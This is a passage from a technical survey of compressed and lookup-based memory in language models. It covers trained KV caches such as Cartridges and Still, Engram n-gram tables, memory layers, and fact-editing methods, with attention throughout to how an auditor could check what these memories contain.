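| Process the document every time | 12.1 s | about 1,200 | 12 days |
| Keep the full cache ready | 2.1 s | about 6,700 | 67 days |

These are rough estimates. If several people ask about the same document at once, the server can share some reads of the full cache, so the Cartridge saves less and takes longer to make up for its training time. If the 30 minutes don't include writing the synthetic conversations, making the Cartridge takes longer than estimated. However, the operator can train at night on GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

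By this calculation, a Cartridge suits a legal code or a product manual better than a patient's record, because a record that changes every week and gets 20 queries a day would need a new Cartridge after 140 queries. Shepard looked at ways to keep such memories current with less compute and found two promising: continuing training from the old memory, and supplying corrections alongside it until the next rebuild. But as revisions accumulated, the model made less use of the corrections on questions that needed two steps of reasoning. Every way of supplying them scored at least 64 points below giving the model the full text.

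### Baseten's compactor

*Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026), from the model-hosting company Baseten, avoids training for each document. It trains a small network once for each model, and that network then compresses the cache of any document in a single pass. In each layer, a fixed set of learned queries attends to the full cache. The queries exchange information with one another, and the network turns each result into one new key and one new value. A single entry can therefore combine information from anywhere in the text, which eviction can't do.

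For Qwen3-4B, the network has about 50 million weights. O'Neill and colleagues trained it on about 120,000 multiple-choice questions, with a loss much like the one for Cartridges. Baseten says the network compresses 8,000 tokens in milliseconds, so each document takes almost no compute.

The paper accompanying Baseten's announcement, *Still* (2026), reports results for texts of 256,000 tokens with the cache compressed 100-fold. The model got 40.7% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 55% with the full cache and 22% without the text, so it kept a little over half of the benefit of having the text. On a summarisation test, it kept 95% of the benefit at 8,000 tokens and 59% at 128,000. The announcement makes a stronger claim, that a model whose cache has shrunk 200-fold "still answers correctly".

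Still can also compress a text piece by piece as it arrives, but O'Neill and colleagues say that exact retrieval remains weak in this mode. Still's performance on long texts also depends heavily on the length of the texts it was trained on. A version trained on 8,000-token texts scored 51.0% at 32,000 tokens but only 1.5% at 128,000, which is worse than having no text. A version trained on 32,000-token texts scored 39.2% at 128,000. Testing only the first version, and only up to 32,000 tokens, would not have revealed the drop at 128,000.

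*Repeated KV cache for long-running agents* (O'Neill, 2026) describes a related risk with summaries. When a model compresses a record, it may leave out a laboratory value that seems unimportant but is needed to answer a later question. Trained caches have the same problem if nothing in their training requires such values.

### How much fits, and how much the model can use

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training input vectors for a particular text until a language model can reproduce the text from them. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. At 17 bits each, 448 tokens need at most about 7,600 bits, which is less than a quarter of the 32,768 bits in a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16-bit precision.

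The Cartridge that had memorised the financial filing showed that reciting a text from start to finish is easier than answering arbitrary questions about it. Badger argues that ordinary training is poorly suited to producing memories that allow access to any part of a text. A model predicting the next token has access to all the earlier tokens and usually needs only a few of them, so training doesn't reward it for packing the whole text into one vector. But a memory that replaces the text has to keep everything, because a later question could be about any part of it.

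Badger also ran the reconstruction test from the first section on a Llama model with about a billion weights, which got 34.8% of the tokens right for 16-token texts but only 5.3% for 512-token texts. With a small transformer trained to reproduce its input, the figure was 95.4% at 256 tokens. But when Badger froze that kind of encoder and trained a second model to copy text with the help of the encoder's vectors, the vectors made no difference at first. They already held the text, but the second model could use them only after it had been trained on the vectors alone.

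*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) compresses text differently. It turns an image of a page into a small number of vectors, called vision tokens, and has a language model read the text back from them. DeepSeek reports about 97% accuracy with up to ten text tokens per vision token and about 60% with twenty. It acknowledges that reading text back isn't enough to validate the method as a memory, and leaves needle-in-a-haystack tests to future work.

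The high accuracy also depends on the text being predictable. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues altered words and sentences so that the model could no longer guess them from context. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, which shows that the model had been guessing much of the text it appeared to read. The model also failed completely on texts of around 10,000 tokens.

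### What the trained keys and values hold

An auditor probably can't identify a Cartridge's entries by finding the tokens with the most similar keys and values. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) explains that trained values can point in any direction, including directions that the model's weights can't produce from real tokens.

The keys could mislead an auditor. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (Diaz, 2025) compared the vectors at many points during training and found that the values often rotated ten times as much as the keys. Diaz concludes that the keys mainly direct queries to the right entries and that the values hold most of the compressed content. The main experiment initialized the Cartridges from a Wikipedia article about gradients and then trained them on patient records. Since the keys hardly moved, an auditor who matched them to tokens might well conclude that the Cartridge stored the article.

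Diaz then replaced the keys of each patient Cartridge with keys trained on a different document and asked the same 200 LongHealth questions. The last column shows the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated.

| | Correct with original keys | Correct with swapped keys | Correct both times | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
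| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The swap reduced the total scores only mildly, as Diaz says, but it changed many individual answers. Llama-3.1-8B lost 42 of its 76 correct answers and gained 34 others. The values seem to hold much of the content, but the keys still affect which facts the model retrieves. The experiment doesn't identify where any particular fact is stored.

Comparing a compressed cache number by number with the original doesn't help much either. *LowRAM* (2026) reports that the error in reconstructing cache vectors is only weakly related to how well the model performs with them.

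### How a set of questions can miss a change

That leaves asking questions. Suppose a patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis. Before the operator trains a Cartridge on her record, someone changes "once a week" to "once a day", which would be a dangerous overdose. An auditor then tests the Cartridge:

| Question | Answer from the true record | Answer from the altered record |
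|---|---|---|
| What does she take for arthritis? | methotrexate | methotrexate |
| What is the dose? | 15 mg | 15 mg |
| Does she have any drug allergies? | penicillin | penicillin |
| How often does she take methotrexate? | once a week | once a day |

An auditor can detect the change only by asking about frequency and knowing the right answer. If the record contains 300 facts and one has been altered, an auditor who tests 60 at random has an 80% chance of missing it. The auditor would have to test 285 to reduce that chance to 5%.

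Real question sets are not random either. Hardalov and colleagues found that the original self-study method tends to produce questions about a document's prose and leave out details such as the figures in its tables. If an auditor generates test questions in the same way, the test will leave out the same details as the training. A Cartridge could then lack a whole table of blood results and still pass. To improve coverage, Hardalov and colleagues ask for 20 different questions at a time and sample longer documents more often.

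The model's answers are unreliable when it is asked whether something is missing from the document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports that models with Cartridges often answer as though the document contained evidence that isn't there. An auditor who asks whether the record mentions a latex allergy might therefore get a false yes.

The questions also need to cover other subjects. When Laguna and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions with an unrelated Cartridge loaded, it disturbed the answers more than the full document did. The model sometimes supported its answers with invented quotations from the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen accuracy on such questions fall only from 54.7% to 54.3%, but they were comparing a small Cartridge with a large one. The problem arises because the training loss above covers only conversations about the document.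 Replacing as little as 1% of the training material with ordinary conversations reduced the interference substantially. Another remedy is to load the Cartridge only when a question seems relevant, and a simple classifier judged relevance correctly more than 90% of the time.

An auditor can read the synthetic conversations used to train a Cartridge. For ten patient records, Laguna and colleagues used 130,872 question-answer pairs, and an auditor could search such a collection for "methotrexate" and find "once a day". A search that found nothing would be weaker evidence about what the Cartridge contains, because the passage was in the model's context when it produced the target probabilities, so these may reflect facts that no conversation mentions. An operator who has to delete a patient's data must delete the conversations as well as the Cartridge.

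### Reconstruction as an audit

An auditor could try to turn the vectors back into text instead of asking questions. *Say More with Less* (2024) presents an early method, which uses a language model's decoder to convert gist vectors into short text prompts that other models can read. The paper judges these prompts by how well they help other models with their tasks, so a prompt can score well without being complete.

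Liang and colleagues' result matters here because a decoder that fills gaps with likely words may hide the change the auditor is looking for. Doctors normally prescribe methotrexate for arthritis once a week, so the decoder may write "once a week" even if the Cartridge makes the model answer "once a day". The auditor should first test the decoder on Cartridges trained on texts with known, implausible alterations, and count how many of those alterations it recovers.

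Making 1,000 Cartridges to train and test a decoder would take about 4,000 GPU-hours at Eyuboglu and colleagues' rate. A compactor like Still would need much less compute because it produces each compressed cache in one pass. It would also make causal tests easier, since a researcher could change one word of the document, compress it again and compare the answers. With Cartridges, two training runs on the same text may differ, so the researcher would need several runs to tell the effect of the word from chance.

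An operator who doubts a Cartridge and still has a trustworthy copy of the document can train a replacement in about four GPU-hours. That is probably less work than finding out what is wrong with the old Cartridge.

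## Engram: a table of vectors looked up by recent tokens

Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, stores part of what a model learned in training, whereas the memories in the previous sections store what a model has read in a conversation or a document. Engram is a very large table of vectors, and the last few tokens determine which rows the model reads. The table is part of the model's weights, so nothing a user writes is stored in it. This design saves computation because a model can have billions of extra weights but read only a few rows for each token.

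Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that names and set phrases mean much the same wherever they occur, yet an ordinary transformer has to work out their meaning each time. In an earlier study they cite, a model processed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its vector for the last token represented a country in the United Kingdom after two layers, a royal title after four, and Diana only after six. A table could supply much of this information in one lookup. The version in the ACL proceedings calls the method Deep Sparse Embedding, but later papers have kept the name Engram.

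### From a phrase to a few rows

Engram first normalises the tokens, so that "Apple", "apple" and "apple" with a space before it all get the same number. This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary by 23%. The lookup therefore also treats "Polish" and "polish" as the same token, although the rest of the model still receives the original tokens.

The module then takes the last two tokens and the last three. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds the last four. There are far too many combinations to give each its own row. V4.1-Flash has 99,092 normalised tokens, which form 9.8 billion possible pairs, and each of its tables has about 16 million rows. A hash function therefore calculates a row number from the tokens. It scrambles the token numbers with fixed arithmetic, divides by the number of rows and uses the remainder. The same phrase always leads to the same row, but many other phrases lead there too, and these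 overlaps are called collisions.

To limit the damage, Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables of different sizes. A small example uses two tables and invented token numbers: "of" is 2, "Wales" is 9, "tax" is 4 and "form" is 8. The hash multiplies the first token by 3 and the second by 5, then combines the results with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ.

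| Phrase | Calculation | Row in a table of 7 | Row in a table of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| of Wales | 6 XOR 45 = 43 | 1 | 10 |
| tax form | 12 XOR 40 = 36 | 1 | 3 |

The phrases collide at row 1 of the first table, so training on either one changes that row. If the best vector were (4, 0) for "of Wales" and (0, 2) for "tax form", the row might end up near (2, 1). In the second table each phrase has its own row, so the model can still distinguish them. The module looks up "Princess of Wales" the same way, in separate tables for three-token phrases. It then joins all the rows it has read into one long vector $e$.

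This vector is the same in every context, so Engram uses a gate to decide how much of it to add:

$$k=W_Ke,\qquad v=W_Ve,\qquad \alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=\alpha v$$

$h$ is the current token's vector in the residual stream, which contains information from earlier text, and $d$ is its number of entries. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales a vector so that its entries have an average square of 1. Suppose $d=4$ and the rescaled $k$ is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the rescaled $h$ is (1, 1, 1, −1), the dot product is 2 and the gate is $\sigma(1)=0.73$. In another context, where the rescaled $h$ is (−1, −1, −1, 1), the gate is 0.27. The gate scales the whole vector, so it can't remove one row that a collision has spoiled and keep the others.

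Finally, the module adds the result to the residual stream. The original design first mixes in results from a few earlier tokens, but DeepSeek left this step out of V4.1-Flash because the gain did not justify the complexity. Only two of the model's layers have such a module. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of a single module, the second layer worked best. By then, one round of attention has provided context for the gate, and later layers have not yet computed the information that the table can supply.

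The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a server can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the GPU is still working on earlier layers. A table of 100 billion weights stored this way slowed two small models by 1.9% and 2.8%. V4.1-Flash reads about 12 KB per token from 203 GB of tables.

Because the addresses are fixed, an auditor can also list every row the model will look up for a text without running the model. But fixed addresses also create a privacy risk, since a log of the row numbers reveals the text. Someone who knows the previous token can find the next one by trial and error, as with a stolen KV cache.

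### Experts or table

DeepSeek's models already have many more weights than they use for any one token. They achieve this with a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The unused experts take up memory but need no computation, and the same is true of the unread rows of a table. So Cheng and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed number of weights should divide them between the two:

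$$P_{\text{experts}}=\rho\,(P_{\text{total}}-P_{\text{active}}),\qquad P_{\text{table}}=(1-\rho)\,(P_{\text{total}}-P_{\text{active}})$$

$P_{\text{active}}$ is the number of weights used per token, and $\rho$ is the share of the remaining weights that goes to experts. The experiments trained models of two sizes, with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, and varied $\rho$ while keeping the total weights and the computation per token constant.

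The prediction error forms a U when plotted against $\rho$. At the larger size, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 20% of these weights in the table. The best share for the table was 20–25% at both sizes. Even with 60% in the table, the model did about as well as with experts alone. Beyond that, it has too few experts left for processing that depends on context, which a fixed table can't do.

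The improvement of 0.0139 lowers perplexity by about 1.4%, a modest gain that requires no extra weights or computation. The optimum is less certain for much larger models, because both models tested had about ten times as many weights as they used per token. DeepSeek seems to have relied on it anyway, since V4.1-Flash has 196 billion of its 748 billion weights (26%) in its tables.

### Results with 27 billion weights

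For the main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. Both use 3.8 billion weights per token. The baseline has 72 experts per layer for the router to choose from. Engram-27B has 55, and a table of 5.7 billion weights makes up the difference.

| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
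| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Engram-27B did better on every test in this comparison, including those not shown here. (The abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the paper's results give 3.0.) The gain was 5 points on reasoning but only 0.2 on recall of obscure facts, which is odd for a memory. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table takes over routine work from the early layers, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. The gain on facts may also be small simply because the experts removed to make room for the table would have stored facts too.

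A version with a larger table (18.5 billion weights) raised the PopQA score to 21.2 but lowered the HumanEval score to 38.4. Cheng and colleagues think this version needed more training. They report no repeated training runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

### Does the table free attention for distant text?

Both models were then trained further on texts of up to 32,768 tokens and evaluated on a set of needle tests. As a control, the middle column below shows an Engram model from earlier in training, when it predicted ordinary text only as well as the finished baseline.

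| Test at 32,768 tokens | MoE-27B | Engram, equal prediction error | Engram, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| One needle among similar ones | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Several values under one key | 92.7 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| Several needles requested at once | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Following a chain of variables | 77.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The often-quoted rise from 84.2 to 97.0 is the largest gain on any of the needle tests, and Engram's better overall performance doesn't fully explain it. Scores on the other needle tests changed by less than 4 points, and the score on the simplest test fell slightly.

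According to Cheng and colleagues, an ordinary transformer spends some of its attention on neighbouring tokens to piece together names and phrases. If a table supplies these, the model can spend more attention on distant text. This is plausible and fits the scores, but their analyses don't include the obvious check of measuring how much attention weight goes to nearby tokens in each model.

An outside reproduction of Engram had mixed results. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added their own version of Engram to two small transformers and tested them on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. In the transformer with 340 million weights, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 69.8% on the easiest of three needle tests but fell from 22.1% to 15.0% on the hardest. In the one with a billion weights, accuracy on the hardest test fell from 25.7% to 16.6%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues were comparing Engram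 with a rival design of their own, and if they put it in their default position, layers 10 and 12, it was much later in the network than the layer Cheng and colleagues recommend. Still, a developer can't assume that adding a table will improve recall from long texts.

### Evidence from inside the model

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs that Engram reduces the processing needed in the early layers. They first took the vector after each layer and applied the model's output step to it, as though that layer were the last. In the Engram models, these predictions were closer to the final ones than in models without Engram, especially in the early layers. This supports the claim that predictions form in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the later layers for reasoning instead.

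Another comparison of the two models' internal vectors used CKA, a measure that is high when inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline. This comparison used only the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so it is weak evidence about anything else the models do.

Cheng and colleagues' third piece of evidence is a set of pictures in which the gate opens widely at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But Engram-27B computes eight gates for each token, and they chose to show the ones that best matched such phrases.

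*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gates in V4.1-Flash much more thoroughly, using 4,000 PopQA questions and ordinary English text. The gates tended to be small for frequent phrases and large for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". So in this model the table seems to matter more for obscure names than for stock phrases like "By the way". The gates also depend heavily on context. For one table's "a good" row, the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in one sentence as in another.

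A wide-open gate doesn't prove that the lookup helped. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) found that, in a small model, the gate began opening wider for frequent phrases early in training and continued to do so after the model's predictions on those phrases had become worse than elsewhere.

### Switching the table off

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero in the trained Engram-27B. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, and kept the least on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the supplied text. This model clearly uses its table to answer factual questions, and it relies mostly on other parts to find answers in a text.

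Without its table, Engram-27B keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score, or about 15, while the baseline, which never had one, scored 48.8. A model trained without a table evidently stores most of the same facts in its weights, so Engram-27B's loss doesn't measure how much a table adds. Some of the loss may also come from the disruption of removing a table the model had always run with, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

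Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, repeated the test on three released models that have such tables. V4.1-Flash has two Engram modules. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one similar module, which uses two- and three-token phrases and doesn't normalise the tokens. LongCat-Flash-Lite, from Meituan, has a table of 31.4 billion weights, which according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) is 46% of the model. Each cell gives the score with the table and without it:

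| | Table | PopQA | MMLU | Belebele (reading) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 203 GB | 44.2 / 20.9 | 88.2 / 82.2 | 93.9 / 89.1 | 96.4 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 102 GB | 36.3 / 26.6 | 86.8 / 85.9 | 93.9 / 91.9 | 87.6 / 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 63 GB | 26.6 / 11.8 | 80.8 / 28.5 | 85.7 / 25.9 | 90.8 / 13.0 |

The first two models follow the pattern of Engram-27B. Without its table, LongCat-Flash-Lite loses nearly all its performance, and its reading score falls to about the level of guessing among four options. This is probably because the table is part of the embedding module, which produces the vectors that enter the first layer, so removing it damages the input to the whole network. The division between a table for facts and a network for reading therefore depends on how the developer builds the table into the model.

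Chen and colleagues report an even larger loss for V4.1-Flash in their own version of PopQA, from 52.4% to about 16%. The model's answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. As with the deleted entry for "Ada" in the first section, nothing in the output shows that part of the memory is missing. An auditor also can't find out which rows hold a particular fact by switching off a whole table.

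### Memory Layers: addresses that depend on context

Engram was not the first large lookup memory. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), from Meta, describes a table of several million pairs of keys and values, all learned in training. The model turns the token's current vector into a query $q$, finds the keys that match it best, and adds up their values in the same way as attention does:

$$I=\text{top-}k(Kq),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in I}s_iv_i,\qquad s=\text{softmax}(K_Iq)$$

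Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) had already introduced a faster method, which builds each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves make a million keys. Since a key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, the model needs to compare the query with only 2,000 half-keys to find the best matches. In that paper, a 12-layer model with one such memory did better than a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast.

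A memory layer's query depends on everything the model has read so far. The layer can therefore read different rows for "the bank" in a text about rivers and in one about loans, whereas Engram reads the same rows in both and uses the gate to adjust their strength. But a server can't fetch a memory layer's rows in advance, because the query isn't computed until the previous layers have finished. For the same reason, an auditor has to run the model on the full text and log which rows it reads.

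*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its module reduces the token's vector to a series of 4-bit codes and looks up the last two or three codes in a table. With only 16 possible codes, there are 4,096 combinations of three, so each can have its own row, without collisions. In models with two billion weights, Lngram beat an MoE baseline by an average of 1.4 points over five tests, and Engram beat the same baseline by 0.8. Lngram's addresses depend on context too, so it loses Engram's advantage for prefetching and auditing.

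### Removing collisions, and closed gates

Lin found that preventing collisions among frequent phrases made no clear difference to prediction error. In the test, each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token phrases, and as many three-token phrases, had its own row. The remaining phrases shared the usual hashed tables, and the total number of weights stayed the same. The average prediction error was 4.4799 without collisions among the frequent phrases and 4.4809 with them, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between training runs. Lin suggests that collisions may help a little by stopping the model from fitting each phrase too closely. The model was tiny by current standards and trained on only 82 million tokens, so the finding may not hold for a model like V4.1-Flash.

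In some models the table brings no benefit. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models called Metis-1.6, describes tables for two- and three-token phrases whose gates closed during training, with no average gate above 0.0141 by the end. Removing the table made one of the models very slightly better, so the developers released both without it, which cut the larger one from 24.35 to 20.80 GB. They attribute the lack of benefit to two recurrent layers that had already combined neighbouring tokens before the table's output arrived. This can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has recurrent layers and clearly uses its table.

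*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mixed result. In a model with 0.92 billion weights, replacing some experts with an ordinary Engram table lowered the average over nine tests from 45.6 to 45.0. Most of the drop came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.0%. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this may be noise. At 2.8 billion weights, Engram raised the average from 52.0 to 52.4. Together, the small-scale studies suggest that Engram has a modest benefit, though not in every design.

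### Two-bit tables

A 203 GB table takes up a lot of GPU memory. Han and colleagues store each row as a short code and a scale. A shared program turns the code back into numbers, and the scale restores the row's original length. At 2 bits per number, the tables of V4.1-Flash shrink to 51 GB. The model's average over 40 tasks barely changed, from 79.8 to 79.9, and its PopQA score fell only from 44.2 to 43.7. LongCat-Flash-Lite did less well, with its HumanEval score falling from 68.9 to 63.4. Restoring the length preserved the models' predictions better than choosing the scale that minimises the rounding error. Stretching the vectors helped in a similar way in the dispute over TurboQuant.

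Compression can harm a model's recall of facts about obscure subjects more than its average score shows. When Chen and colleagues reduced the tables of V4.1-Flash to about 1 bit per number, the model's PopQA score fell by 3.9 points. The loss was 1.5 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 6.2 points for the least popular quarter. An auditor who tests a compressed table only with questions about famous people will therefore underestimate the damage.

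Chen and colleagues found that the usual remedy, storing frequently used rows more precisely, works worse than choosing lookups at random, because those rows tend to have small gates. Their method first reads a 1-bit version of every row, which is enough to calculate the gate almost exactly. The server then fetches more bits only for lookups with large gates. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowered the PopQA score by about one point.

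### Tables filled from another model

A developer can fill a table with vectors from an existing model instead of training it from scratch. Cheng, Guan and colleagues took the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens and ran each through Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model from Alibaba. They stored its internal vector for the last token as that phrase's row and kept the row fixed. The new model learned only how to convert and gate these vectors. It uses the longest stored phrase that matches the end of the text, or an ordinary hashed table if none matches. With 2.8 billion trained weights, this model averaged 53.9 over the nine tests, 1.4 points more than with Engram alone. The count of trained weights excludes about 12 GB of borrowed vectors per table, which the other models lacked.

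Reusing a table doesn't always work. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a smaller model could use a table trained with another model, but the extra weights were counterproductive in a variant with one setting changed. *TF-Engram* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training the table by filling it with vectors from a separate text encoder, which raised Qwen3-0.6B's average score over ten tests from 57.6 to 59.4. *NGM* (2026) stores no table and builds phrase vectors from the model's own token embeddings.

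Tables like those of Cheng, Guan and colleagues have an advantage over hashed tables for auditing because every row belongs to one known phrase. An auditor can search the list of phrases for a patient's name. If the name is there, its row contains whatever the larger model associated with it, and the auditor may not have access to that model's training data.

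## Editing lookup memories and reading their contents

Anyone can work out which rows an Engram model reads for the phrase "Princess of Wales", but an auditor cannot tell from a row's address what the row contains. If those rows held the model's knowledge of her, a developer could correct a fact by changing them or delete it by clearing them. Two methods from 2026 write facts into such tables with good results, though the old fact can remain in the model after the edit.

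### Editing ordinary weights

Facts in ordinary weights have no addresses, so researchers had to find them before they could edit them. ROME (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) locates them with a causal intervention, which *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The researchers corrupt the vectors for her name, which lowers the probability of "French". They then restore one internal vector at a time from the uncorrupted run and measure how much of that probability returns.

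The test usually points to a feed-forward layer at the last token of the name. Let $k$ be the vector that enters the second matrix $W$ of that layer, and $v^*$ an output that would make the model answer "English". ROME changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the vectors that other inputs send to this matrix. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k$ had length one, this would be the delta-rule write from Qwen3.5's recurrent layers at full strength. It would also cause the same interference, because any input whose vector overlaps with $k$ gets a different output, as Ada and Ben did when the layer stored Cara. Including $C$ steers the change away from directions that other inputs use a lot.

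In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where restoring a vector recovered the fact did not predict the layer where an edit worked best. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

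Later methods make many edits at once and protect other knowledge better. MoEEdit (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models and makes changes only in directions that a sample of unrelated inputs doesn't use. It is the most relevant baseline for editing a lookup table.

### EngramEdit: one fact, several phrases

Suppose a developer wants to change Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N. "The employer of Alex" and "the workplace of Alex" lead to different rows, so EngramEdit first has the model write four alternative wordings. It then searches for a vector $\delta$ that makes the model predict "Lab N" for all five wordings when added to the table's output at the last token of the name. Finally, it spreads $\delta$ over the rows that the wordings read, choosing the row changes $u_j$ that minimise

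$$\sum_{p}\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in p}u_j-\delta_p\Big\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far each wording $p$ is from its target. The second penalises large changes, with a bigger $\lambda$ for short or frequent phrases because the model looks them up for more unrelated text.

As an example, take two wordings, rows that hold a single number, and a target change of 6. With the published settings, $\lambda$ is 0.41 for a two-token phrase and 0.11 for a three-token phrase, if neither occurs in the text used to count frequencies. The solution is:

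| Phrase | Wordings that read it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| of Alex | both | 1.96 |
| employer of Alex | the first | 3.64 |
| workplace of Alex | the second | 3.64 |

Each wording gets 5.60 of the 6 it needs. "The boss of Alex" was not among the wordings, but it gets 1.96 because it uses the row for "of Alex". "A friend of Alex" also gets 1.96, although it has nothing to do with his employer. If all three rows had a penalty of 0.11, the shared row would change by 3.86, which would help new wordings more but also disturb unrelated text more.

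EngramEdit stores these changes in a separate list under the exact phrase, not in the hashed table, and the model adds them whenever the phrase occurs. Hash collisions therefore can't spread an edit to other phrases. An auditor who has the list can also read every edited phrase, which no method for editing ordinary weights allows.

### Success, new wordings and damage

Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model from the previous section whose table feeds its first layer. They made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is easier to achieve than making the model produce the new answer.

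| Percentage correct | Edited prompt | New wordings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning expert weights | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning table rows | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

The last two methods change only the lookup entries for phrases that end at the last token of the name, and both did little damage to facts about other subjects. But editing only the lookup table can still do damage. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the rows for every token of the prompt, the score on other subjects fell to 66.6%, close to MoEEdit's. That version also changed the shared hashed rows, so collisions may have added to the damage. EngramEdit's better results on new wordings come largely from the extra wordings used during editing. Without the extra wordings, EngramEdit scored 75.0%,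 and with them, the score for fine-tuning only the name's entries rose to 90.7%. EngramEdit also solves for all the wordings together, and when Cai and colleagues solved for each one separately, success on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, fell from 97.3% to 57.4%.

The results on ZsRE are less favourable to EngramEdit. After 2,000 edits, the model edited with EngramEdit got about 13% of the unrelated questions it had originally answered correctly wrong, compared with about 6% for MoEEdit. Cai and colleagues point out that some weight editors also gained correct answers on these questions, which raises their totals. But all four weight editors in this comparison also lost fewer correct answers than EngramEdit.

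Edits that share a phrase are the main cause of failure. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 facts shared at least one edited phrase with another fact, and 48 of them failed, compared with one of the other 4,567. On unrelated questions, about 80% of the new errors came from prompts for which the model looked up phrases edited only for some other fact.

The tests don't check whether editing one fact about a subject changes the model's answers about that subject's other facts. EngramEdit changes the rows that the model reads at the last token of a name, which it looks up using the phrases of two to four tokens that end there. If the name has four or more tokens, every question about that person reads the same rows at that point, so changing a patient's dose could affect the answer about her allergies. The method does penalise changes to how the model continues "[name] is a", but CounterFact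 checks for damage only on other subjects, and ZsRE only on unrelated questions.

The model could sometimes combine edited facts to answer a question, such as "Who is the head of state of the country Fernando Santos is a citizen of?" When EngramEdit had changed both facts and the model wrote out its steps, it answered about 25% of such questions correctly, compared with about 9% for the best weight editor. Without written steps, EngramEdit did hardly better than fine-tuning. Writing "Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom" puts "the United Kingdom" into the text, so the next lookup can find the second edited fact.

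All of this comes from one model with an unusual table. Cai and colleagues derive a version for gated tables like those in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but don't test it.

### "User as Engram": personal facts as row changes

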